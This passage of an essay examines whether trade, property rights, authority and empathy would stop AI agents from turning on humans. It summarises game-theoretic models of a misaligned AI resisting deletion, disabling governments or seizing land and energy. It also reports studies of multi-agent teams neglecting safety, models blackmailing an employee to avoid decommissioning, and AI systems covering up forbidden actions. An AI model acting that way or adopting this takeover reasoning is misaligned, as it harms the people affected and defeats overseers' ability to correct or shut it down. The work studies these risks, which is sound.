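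Later studies have tested authority in settings closer to how companies use AI. In some, models can fine each other in public-goods games, where reasoning models have sometimes cooperated less than simpler ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how sharing a job among a group of agents affects safety. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

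In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching enough of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost more than $1,400 per patient even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily. The agents had to choose between safety and money, and teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

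The teams did worse because each programmer finished its own part and left the whole program to somebody else, not because they were malicious. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it would let patients die, and to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between the two on this task.

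Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't help either, and neither did having programmers report concerns to the manager. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals from the manager.

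The study's setting is very different from the one Hobbes described, since the agents all worked for the same side and none attacked another. The safety lead repaired other agents' work and didn't punish anyone, so the study can't show whether AI agents respond to penalties. It does support a narrower argument for a state, that well-meaning bystanders may do nothing until one of them has both the duty and the power to act.

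The second programming task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on it, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. For this task, they gave the authority to an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. Opus 4.1 had shown the clearest gap on this task, and its teams with an ethics lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than those of a single agent.

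## Trade and mutual dependence

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu wrote that peace is the natural effect of trade. Two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one needs to buy and the other to sell. He did not think commerce made people kind, and complained that people in trading countries charged money even for small acts of humanity. Because his argument requires only self-interest, it appeals to people who doubt that AI agents would care about humans.

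The English journalist Norman Angell applied the argument to industrial economies in *The Great Illusion* (1910). Conquerors had once carried off gold and cattle, he argued, but an industrial country's wealth lay in credit, contracts and the work of its people. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would also ruin German merchants who relied on London's credit. Angell concluded that war would be unprofitable, but he never said that it could not happen.

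The argument that trade discourages violence assumes that the trading partner makes something worth having, that conquest would destroy most of that output, and that the trade will continue. Any of these assumptions could fail with AI.

### Trade and war between states

The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett published the best-known test of the idea in 1999. For each year from 1885 to 1992, they looked at which pairs of states had a militarised dispute, which could be anything from a threat of force to full war. They measured dependence as trade between the two states as a share of national income, and used the figure for the less dependent state because it was freer to fight. After allowing for distance, alliances, relative power and democracy, they found that when dependence was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of a dispute was roughly a third to a half lower,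 depending on the sample and the method.

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) covered disputes from 1950 to 1992 and added a measure of how freely money could cross borders. With this measure included, neither trade nor democracy had much effect of its own on conflict. Gartzke argues that investors flee when a leader threatens war, so leaders of open economies threaten less often and rivals believe them when they do. In an earlier analysis, he found that the least economically free countries were about 14 times as prone to conflict as the freest. Allan Dafoe later found errors in the 2007 analysis, and democracy again had an effect when he corrected them.

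Such data don't clearly show whether trade prevents war, because states also avoid trading with countries they expect to fight. Researchers who tried to estimate both effects at once have reached opposite conclusions. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites a 1999 survey which found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. It also cites two studies by the economist Saumitra Jha that separate cause from effect better. The first compared Indian towns that had been medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other, with similar towns that had not been ports. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were about five times less prone to religious riots. In the second, Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis some Israeli or Palestinian shares to trade before the 2015 election, which made them more likely to vote for parties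 that favoured the peace process. The voters had too little money at stake to be protecting their investments, but they seem to have learned something about what conflict does to an economy, which is a different mechanism from Angell's.

The usual objection is the First World War, in which Germany fought Britain, its largest export market in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland answers that leaders act on expected rather than current trade. A state that depends on foreign goods and expects to lose access to them has a reason to seize them while it can. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil until it cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Copeland argues that German leaders in 1914 similarly feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials. His theory fits Japan better than Germany, whose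 trade was still growing when the war began. It is also easy to attribute such expectations to leaders in hindsight.

Trade probably makes war somewhat less likely, but the effect may reverse when one side expects the other to cut off trade.

### Why current law may set humans and AI against each other

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, who also applied the bargaining model of war to AI, think that giving owners the legal right to delete AI agents at will makes violence more likely. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib said that how very capable AI agents treat humans will depend significantly on how humans treat them.

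Salib and Goldstein consider a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. If 40 per cent of its goals overlap with its owner's, a replacement with 80 per cent overlap would be far more valuable to the owner, who will therefore want to delete or retrain the original. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police and the government, because they would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein represent the result with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

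| AI's payoff, then humans' payoff | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like Pinker's game between two neighbours. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither had attacked, each would have got 3,000.

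Salib and Goldstein define an attack as any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. By that definition, companies already attack their models whenever they retire one, and so far the models have been too weak to do much to stop them.

They assume in their numbers that striking first brings a large advantage, but admit that other games are possible. In some of those, each side would be happy to leave the other alone as long as the other did the same. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

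Threatening the AI with punishment would not help in this game, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Forbidding deletion while letting owners keep the AI at work on human tasks would not help much either. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if humans became kinder and left it alone, the AI would do better by attacking them.

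The arrangement is also fragile. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 of what an unopposed attack would bring them, or the AI will not obey. They must also keep more than 3,000, or they will not exploit the AI. Both conditions can be met only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of protection will get the two sides out of it. The protection also takes something from humans for as long as it lasts, so an AI would have good reason to expect them to withdraw it.

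### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. A seller and a buyer who can't rely on a court also face a small prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping the bargain.

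Salib and Goldstein have ordinary contracts in mind, such as one in which an AI agent designs a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. The AI would need property rights so that its owner could not take the computing time back, and the right to sue so that customers could not simply threaten it. A contract in which humans and AI agents promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

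One such trade brings each side 3, while a successful attack brings the attacker 5,000 but ends the trading. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so two sides that expect to trade for longer than that would prefer peace.

That sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and write that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but for a sufficiently impatient agent no number of trades is enough. Suppose the agent values a gain one round of trade later at a fraction δ, its discount factor, of the same gain now. An endless series of 3s is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. How patient the agent must be depends on how often they trade. With one trade a day, it has to value a gain next year at about 80 per cent of the same gain today. With one trade a year, it has to care about the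 next few centuries almost as much as about the present.

Trust still matters even if the agent is patient. Someone who trades with an attacker gets nothing, so each side will attack if it is sure the other is about to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI should keep trading only if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to do so too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI agents are still weak. Humans could dominate such agents, so sharing the gains with them would mean giving up something humans could have kept, which would make their good intentions believable.

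The most serious difficulty is that trade can keep the peace only if it has no foreseeable end. An honest last trade is worth 3 and an attack is worth 5,000, so an AI that knew when it would stop needing people would attack by then at the latest. People who foresaw that date would have a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AI agents some rights that humans have. They would not let AI agents improve themselves or copy themselves freely, because the agents' power could grow too fast for any bargain to last. They would also give the agents no broad right to privacy, because humans need to know how powerful the agents are. The law could also impose duties on AI agents and enforce them with fines once the agents had money to lose. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AI agents with rights would have less incentive to deceive and manipulate people.

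Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights might also make a catastrophe worse, if an AI used its earnings to become too strong to need people. They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, an AI of moderate power without rights is practically certain to attack, so rights would at worst delay the war. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe would reject that assumption. If most such AI agents would never have attacked, giving them rights adds the danger that they grow too strong and prevents far fewer attacks than the model implies.

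### An AI too strong to punish

An AI far stronger than any government has no reason to fear a court. Thompson (2025) asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* how such an AI would treat people if it gave no weight to their welfare. In his example, a superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc.

In his first case, humans can still punish theft, so the AI buys its zinc, provided that punishing theft would leave humans better off than tolerating it. In the second, humans cannot punish theft, but several equally strong AIs rule different areas. People whose AI steals everything can move part of their production to a rival's territory, so an AI that wants zinc next year will take only some of it. This protects miners who can leave, but it doesn't protect the land they leave behind, and an AI that wanted the land might prefer that they go.

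In the third case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can escape. Thompson compares it to Olson's settled bandit. It can seize everything this year and get S, after which people have little reason to produce and it collects only s in each later year. Or it can take a moderate tax T every year and leave people enough to make further work worthwhile. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax when

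T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), so the condition is

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose seizure brings an AI 10 once and then 1 a year from the ruined people, while a tax brings 4 every year. The AI will tax if it values next year's income at more than 6/9, or about two-thirds, of this year's. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be that patient, since it need not die. He concludes that it would rule as a "rational autocrat" and might even commit to a fixed tax so that people would dare to produce more.

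Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, meaning that people left with something to work for yield more than what remains after they have lost everything. That is reasonable when the wealth comes from human work. But if the AI could put its own machines on the land it seized, it might get 5 a year from that land. The threshold would then be 6/5, and since a discount factor can't be above 1, the AI would not choose to tax, however patient it was.

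Patience would make conquest more attractive to an AI. Suppose conquest is so destructive that the AI has a net loss of 20 in the first year, and then gets 5 a year from its machines instead of the 4 a year it would have collected in tax. An impatient AI would leave people alone, but one with a discount factor above 0.96 would accept the loss to gain the extra 1 a year.

Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where producers who feared bandits used this method to get them to trade on credit. The AI will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than its best alternative. If the zinc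 is worth 5 and the alternative is worth 4, the AI has to value zinc delivered later at 80 per cent or more of its value now. This also depends on the AI needing human miners, since an AI that could mine zinc itself would not need to pay people for it.

Thompson writes that the worst outcome requires failures of punishment, escape and patience all at once. He should have added a fourth condition, that human work is no longer worth much. He also argues that an AI that enslaved people would give them food and healthcare to the extent that this raised their output. That incentive can offer little protection, since many eighteenth-century sugar planters in the Caribbean found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep alive the ones they had.

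### Comparative advantage and the price of staying alive

Thompson, Salib and Goldstein all argue that people could remain worth trading with even if AI agents were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Salib and Goldstein's example is a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

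Ricardo's principle is correct, but it guarantees only that some trade would benefit both sides. The weaker side might still earn too little to live on, and the stronger side might still prefer theft to trade.

A robot can make 1,000 computer chips or do 100 server repairs in a day, while a person can make 1 chip or do 2 repairs. In the time each takes to do one repair, the robot could make 10 chips and the person could make half a chip. So although the robot is better at both jobs, both gain if the person does repairs for the robot in exchange for between half a chip and 10 chips each. The person can earn at most 20 chips a day this way, by doing 2 repairs for 10 chips each.

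The person also needs food, warmth and somewhere to live, all of which take land and energy. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce 250 chips a day, renting that land and energy would cost about that much. A worker earning 20 chips a day could not afford it and would starve, even though there would still be gains from trade.

Now suppose the person owns the land. An AI that leaves her alone and buys her repairs at the lowest possible price gains 19 chips a day. If it seizes the land, it gains 250 chips a day but loses the 19 from trade, so it is 231 chips a day better off. Even if the AI loses 100,000 chips in seizing the land, it recovers them in about 14 months.

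Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. They say that trade can last as long as the AI is short of something that people don't use up. If it is short of chips, which people don't use up, it may gladly pay people in food and medicine to look after its servers. If it is short of energy, it will do better to take over the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark". They hope that a powerful AI would end the energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. It might, but even with plentiful fusion, an AI with unlimited ambitions would have other uses for the land and the energy.

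Yudkowsky makes the same objection in his essay about sunlight. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would not miss $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who asks. People could offer to work for the AI in exchange for sunlight, but that would help only if they could use the sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky writes that European settlers in America could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans, but that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

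The same problem could arise between human states. Conquering Mexico would make no sense for the United States today, largely because a conqueror can't easily steal the willing work of skilled people. If machines did nearly all the work, a conqueror could run the captured mines, land and power stations with copies of its own AI. Conquest has been profitable before in favourable conditions. The political scientist Peter Liberman found that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from occupied Western Europe, contrary to what Angell would have expected.

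Human work might keep its value for longer than these examples suggest. Salib and Goldstein point out that robots may stay clumsy at some delicate tasks, and that AI agents trained on human writing might prefer humans to do some things. In the discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post about their article, a reader asked whether AI agents with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited the economic idea of cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufactured goods became cheap, and manufacturing's share of the economy shrank. Slow human services could similarly take up a growing share of spending once machines have made everything else cheap. But somebody has to want those services and be able to pay for them. People will presumably keep wanting human nurses and musicians, which would keep money moving among humans but give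 an AI no reason to value them.

People who own land could also live without working. In the example, the owner could rent hers out for 250 chips a day and live very well. The AI would save that rent by stealing the land, so her safety depends on how much the AI would lose by doing so. Barnett, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, counted other agents' trust among those losses, and a different argument for giving AI agents property is based on this.

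### Property without work

*The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), an essay by Guive Assadi, accepts that human labour may become worthless. But it argues that AI agents with their own property would leave human property alone, because an agent that helped to rob humans would have to worry about being robbed next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

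Assadi's example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing. He points to the Bolsheviks, who seized most land and factories after 1917. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of this.

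The Bolsheviks, however, threatened almost every owner in the country. Theft from a clearly marked group is a harder case for Assadi. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and adopted a government modelled on the American one. President Andrew Jackson's administration removed them anyway in the 1830s. Assadi replies that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. But white Americans did not conclude that their own farms were in danger, and they planted cotton on the Cherokee's land. By contrast, Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. The merchants' creditors could not recover their loans, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese. Fear seems to spread when the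 victims owe money to many other people, and much less when others can tell themselves that they are different from the victims.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that AI agents could draw a clear line between those who do useful work and those who do none, and rob only the second group. Assadi answered that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete too but may still own what it earned, so it would not want a rule that the useless lose everything. This argument assumes that AI keeps improving long after it has overtaken humans and that older models cannot upgrade themselves. Filan found the first assumption plausible.

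Filan then asked about pigs, which humans kill without worrying that this sets a bad example for a future AI that might kill humans. Assadi said that pigs can't take part in a system of mutual restraint, and that most people have never thought about what a stronger AI might learn from their behaviour, whereas AI agents could not avoid thinking about their successors. But Filan noted that even most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarians. They have thought about those risks more than most, so the fear of being treated the same way by a stronger AI may be a rather weak motive for restraint.

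Assadi was also somewhat concerned about chain reactions. Each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to rob humans, but once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. If each AI agent had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would try is 39 per cent with a hundred agents and 92 per cent with five hundred. He suggested that AI agents might police each other to protect the system.

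The argument fails if one AI becomes far more powerful than all the others, because it would have nobody to fear. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway burst of self-improvement in software at 5 to 10 per cent. The argument would also fail if AI agents could coordinate so well that they didn't need property rules that include humans. He doubts this, because even very clever agents have secrets and may break promises, and neural networks are hard to inspect. Gaps in sophistication need not lead to theft either. Amazon understands contracts far better than a man who sells ice cream on the beach, and it doesn't take his cart. But the police and the courts protect the ice-cream seller, and humans would need someone to protect them in the same way.

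In the interview, Assadi guessed that the risk of extinction or something similar would be about 5 to 10 per cent if AI had property rights, as he advises, and perhaps twice that if it didn't. Part of the difference is that AI agents without any rights would have a grievance, and so an obvious reason to unite against humans. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

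It is less clear who would pay to build an AI that kept its own wages. Filan suggested in his interview with Salib that such rights might amount to a pause in AI development. Assadi answered that companies would have to train AI agents that chose to hand over their wages, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that a company able to do that could probably train an AI to do whatever else the company wanted, and would not need property rights to be safe. Assadi replied that the values of AI agents may drift over generations, and that property rights would protect people when alignment no longer did. He also suggested that the developer could keep a share of the AI's earnings.

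### Trade among AI agents

In some ways AI agents would be ideal trading partners for each other. They could trade very quickly. At one trade every two seconds, two agents would complete Salib and Goldstein's 1,667 trades in under an hour, though each trade might be very small. Agents with different designs would be good at different things, and each could check the other's record before every deal.

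But an AI may be worth much less alive to another AI than a person is to another person. A baker's skill dies with him, so a neighbour who wants bread has to keep him alive and reasonably content. An AI's skill is stored in a file that a rival can steal and run. The rival can also fill the captured computers with copies of itself. Filan raised this possibility, noting that Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn Alaskans into copies of themselves. In Thompson's terms, the yearly yield after seizure could be nearly as high as before, and higher than anything the victim would willingly give.

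The weaker agent's best protection may be its ability to destroy what the stronger one wants. Assadi argued that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so agents that expected an attack could threaten to blow up their own data centre or delete their files. Filan replied that as computers become more valuable, their owners will spend more on protecting them. Neither claimed to know which side this would favour.

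Weaker agents could also go on strike. Filan imagined an economy in which the most capable AI agents do 60 per cent of the work, less capable ones do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the strongest agents robbed the humans, the others might refuse to work for the same wages, for fear of being robbed next. Assadi added that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. An AI that destroyed the existing ones would then have to build replacements, so it would gain little.

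Humans would be safe in that economy because the weaker AI agents would see an attack on humans as a warning that they could be next. If the strongest agents could convince the weaker ones that only humans were at risk, for instance by giving them a share of the land, they would not strike.

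## Literacy, empathy and reasoning

Trade and deterrence restrain an agent only while it has something to gain from peace or lose in a war. People who care about others, or who think that a stranger's interests count as much as their own, may hold back even when they could attack without losing anything. If AI agents were like that, people would be safe with them even after human labour had lost its value.

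The historian Lynn Hunt argued in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that reading taught Europeans to care about strangers. Eighteenth-century novels, especially those written as letters, let readers into the private thoughts of people unlike themselves. The heroine of Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) is a fifteen-year-old servant whose master keeps trying to seduce her, and gentlemen who ignored their own maids wept over her letters. Hunt thought such readers could more easily imagine what a man felt on the rack, and so came to see torture as an outrage. Pinker took up the idea in *Better Angels* (2011). His talk *The Decline of Violence* (2012) counts the spread of literacy among the causes of the campaigns against slavery and witch-hunting, and notes that new technologies for spreading ideas often come before humanitarian reforms.

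In the proposed causal chain, reading gives people practice in perspective-taking, or working out what another being thinks or feels, whether or not one cares about that being. Perspective-taking then leads to empathic concern, or caring how that being fares, which makes people less willing to commit or tolerate cruelty.

### Novels and humanitarian reform

In France, the number of new novels rose during roughly the same period as humanitarian reform. Hunt counted 8 new French novels in 1701, 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789, the year of the Declaration of the Rights of Man. Opinion turned against torture in the 1760s, after a court in Toulouse had the Protestant merchant Jean Calas broken on the wheel for a murder he almost certainly did not commit. In 1780 the king abolished the use of torture to extract confessions.

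The dates fit less well elsewhere. Frederick the Great abolished most judicial torture in Prussia in June 1740, five months before Richardson's *Pamela* came out. England had stopped torturing suspects a century earlier, but its Parliament kept adding hanging offences while people were reading Richardson's novels. There were about 50 such offences in 1688 and more than 200 by 1815. British ships also carried more captives across the Atlantic in the second half of the eighteenth century than in the first.

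The legal historian John Langbein has a legal explanation for the end of torture. Continental courts had needed either two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime, so they tortured suspects to get confessions. When judges gained the power to impose lesser punishments, such as the galleys or the workhouse, on weaker evidence, they had less need for torture. That change began in the seventeenth century, before the novels credited with increasing empathy were published.

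Books more plausibly helped end the slave trade. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his autobiography in 1789, and it went through nine editions in five years. In 1792 about 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade. But Quakers and other churchgoers organised much of that campaign, and it is hard to say how many people signed because of something they had read. Thomas Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, although he told his nephew in 1787 that the novels of Laurence Sterne were the best course of morality ever written.

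Even if Hunt is right, her theory explains a change in laws and public punishments much better than the fall in murder. Homicide in England had already fallen substantially by 1740, and few of the young men involved in tavern stabbings read epistolary novels.

### What fiction does to its readers

In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano tested whether reading literary fiction makes people better at recognizing what others feel. Participants spent a few minutes reading either literary fiction, by authors such as Chekhov and Don DeLillo, or something else, such as a magazine article about the history of the potato. Everyone then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described what each person was feeling. In the first of five experiments, the fiction readers got about two more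 right. Kidd and Castano reported that popular fiction did not have the same effect, and suggested that literary writers leave readers to work out more about the characters.

Other psychologists could not reproduce the result. Three research groups pooled their attempts in 2016, with 792 participants, and found no benefit from reading a single literary passage. Another team repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018, and Kidd and Castano's was one of the eight that did not replicate. The 2016 study did find that people who had read more fiction over their lives scored higher on the test. Fiction may teach people to read faces, or people who are interested in others may like novels.

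In 2018, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir published a meta-analysis of 14 experiments. They found that reading fiction improved scores on tests of social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with reading nonfiction or nothing. An effect that small means a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if fiction had no effect.

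These experiments don't refute Hunt, because her readers spent years with novels rather than ten minutes. A small change in millions of people could also matter politically. But her theory depends on readers treating people better, and a test of whether someone can tell "irritated" from "bored" in a photograph shows very little about how they treat people.

### Understanding people without caring about them

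Perspective-taking and empathic concern usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. People with psychopathy feel little guilt or concern for others, and some are very good at charming and cheating people. In 2003 Rebecca Richell and colleagues gave men in British prisons the Eyes test, which Kidd and Castano would later use. The psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others. Many autistic people show roughly the opposite pattern. They may struggle to work out what someone is thinking, but they care as much as anyone when they learn that the person is unhappy.

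In a 2018 study, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners could take another person's point of view when the task required it, but were less likely than other prisoners to do so automatically. Most people can't help noticing how a situation looks to someone else, which makes it harder to ignore the harm they do. Psychopaths seem able to avoid considering another person's point of view until it is useful to them.

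Concern does not reliably lead to kindness either. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel acts like a spotlight, focusing our concern on one person and leaving out everyone else. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old waiting for treatment for a fatal disease. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were much more willing to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. Empathy also favours people who look and talk like us. It can even cause violence, as when white mobs in the American South lynched black men out of sympathy for white women whom the men had supposedly attacked.

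Bloom wants people to care about everyone's welfare and think carefully about how to improve it, without having to share anyone's pain. His argument is therefore a smaller problem for AI than for Hunt. An AI agent would not need to feel a stranger's distress as its own, and might avoid the favouritism that comes with such feelings. But it would need to care about people, and nobody has shown that reading alone produces such concern.

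Human concern for AI agents would probably be as lopsided as Bloom describes. In a 2018 experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, a small humanoid robot begged people not to switch it off, and 13 of the 43 people who heard the plea left it on. A program in a distant data centre has no face and may never beg, so it would get much less sympathy, whatever its interests were.

### Which link could fail in a language model

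A large language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, including most of the novels that Hunt discusses, but exposure to these texts is not enough to make it kind.

The first link, from reading to understanding other people, seems to hold for AI. A language model learns to predict the next word, and working out what a jealous husband believes and wants helps it predict what he will say next. But its training rewards accurate predictions of what torturers and swindlers say as much as of what their victims say. Nothing in this favours the victims, so the second link, from understanding to concern, may not hold.

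Better perspective-taking would make an AI model a more effective blackmailer, because it can only think of a threat if it understands what the victim would be afraid of. Anthropic has tested its models in a fictional scenario in which an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

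### Whether the right text improves conduct

The blackmail results led Anthropic to study what a model has to read to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mostly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It measured how often each took a harmful action in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Both models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither could have read about them.

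The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. The average rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With almost three times as much of this text, it fell to about 1 per cent.

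A quite different set of examples worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a human user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, for instance on a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

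Kutasov and colleagues also in effect tested a machine version of Hunt's theory. They suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its initial training text, and that this text included a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. One clue was that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was about blackmail, but in one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) similarly found that teaching models the content of a document like the constitution improved how they generalised from later alignment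 training.

So text can change a model's conduct, but apparently by a different route from the one Hunt described. The readers she described learned to imagine a victim's suffering, whereas the models seem to have learned what sort of character an AI is supposed to be and then played that character. Some of the most useful stories had no victim and showed an AI setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The choice of texts therefore matters much more than the amount, because having read novels like *Clarissa* will not help a model that bases its conduct on a story about a murderous computer.

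One result suggests that the models had not fully taken on the character. After the training, their answers differed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never took the harmful action in these tests.

The tests also covered only a few kinds of temptation, and a model can score well on them but behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

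Seven months later, a colleague was more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He noted that Claude and other AI systems had by then attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they knew to be forbidden.

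The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tested models that were already old, and showed that some texts have effects well beyond their subject matter, though many they tried did not. Lindsey was writing about all of Anthropic's training, after the company had used these methods on much more capable models for about a year. Developers can evidently give a model something that works like concern in many situations. As with Jefferson's reading, they can't yet tell in which situations it will stop working.

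### The escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer proposed how people might come to respect strangers without first feeling anything for them. Humans evolved to care about their relatives and people who return favours. But they also have to justify their actions to each other. A man who takes the best meat can't defend himself by saying that it is good for him, because everyone else could say the same. He needs a reason the others could accept, which has to treat his interests as no more important than theirs. Once he accepts this within his village, he has no good reason to treat outsiders' interests as less important.

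Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on it may end up further than they meant to go. Abolitionists, for example, asked slaveholders who believed in natural rights why those rights depended on skin colour.

Pinker made "the escalator of reason" one of his main explanations for the decline in violence. He pointed out that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade in the twentieth century, especially on abstract reasoning, and he suggested that moral reasoning had improved too. But scores kept rising from the 1960s to the 1980s while violent crime also rose in most Western countries, which fits this idea poorly. Pinker has since said that Enlightenment humanism, which bases morality on reason, comes closest to a unified theory of the decline. He credits his wife, the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, with showing him how the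 argument works.

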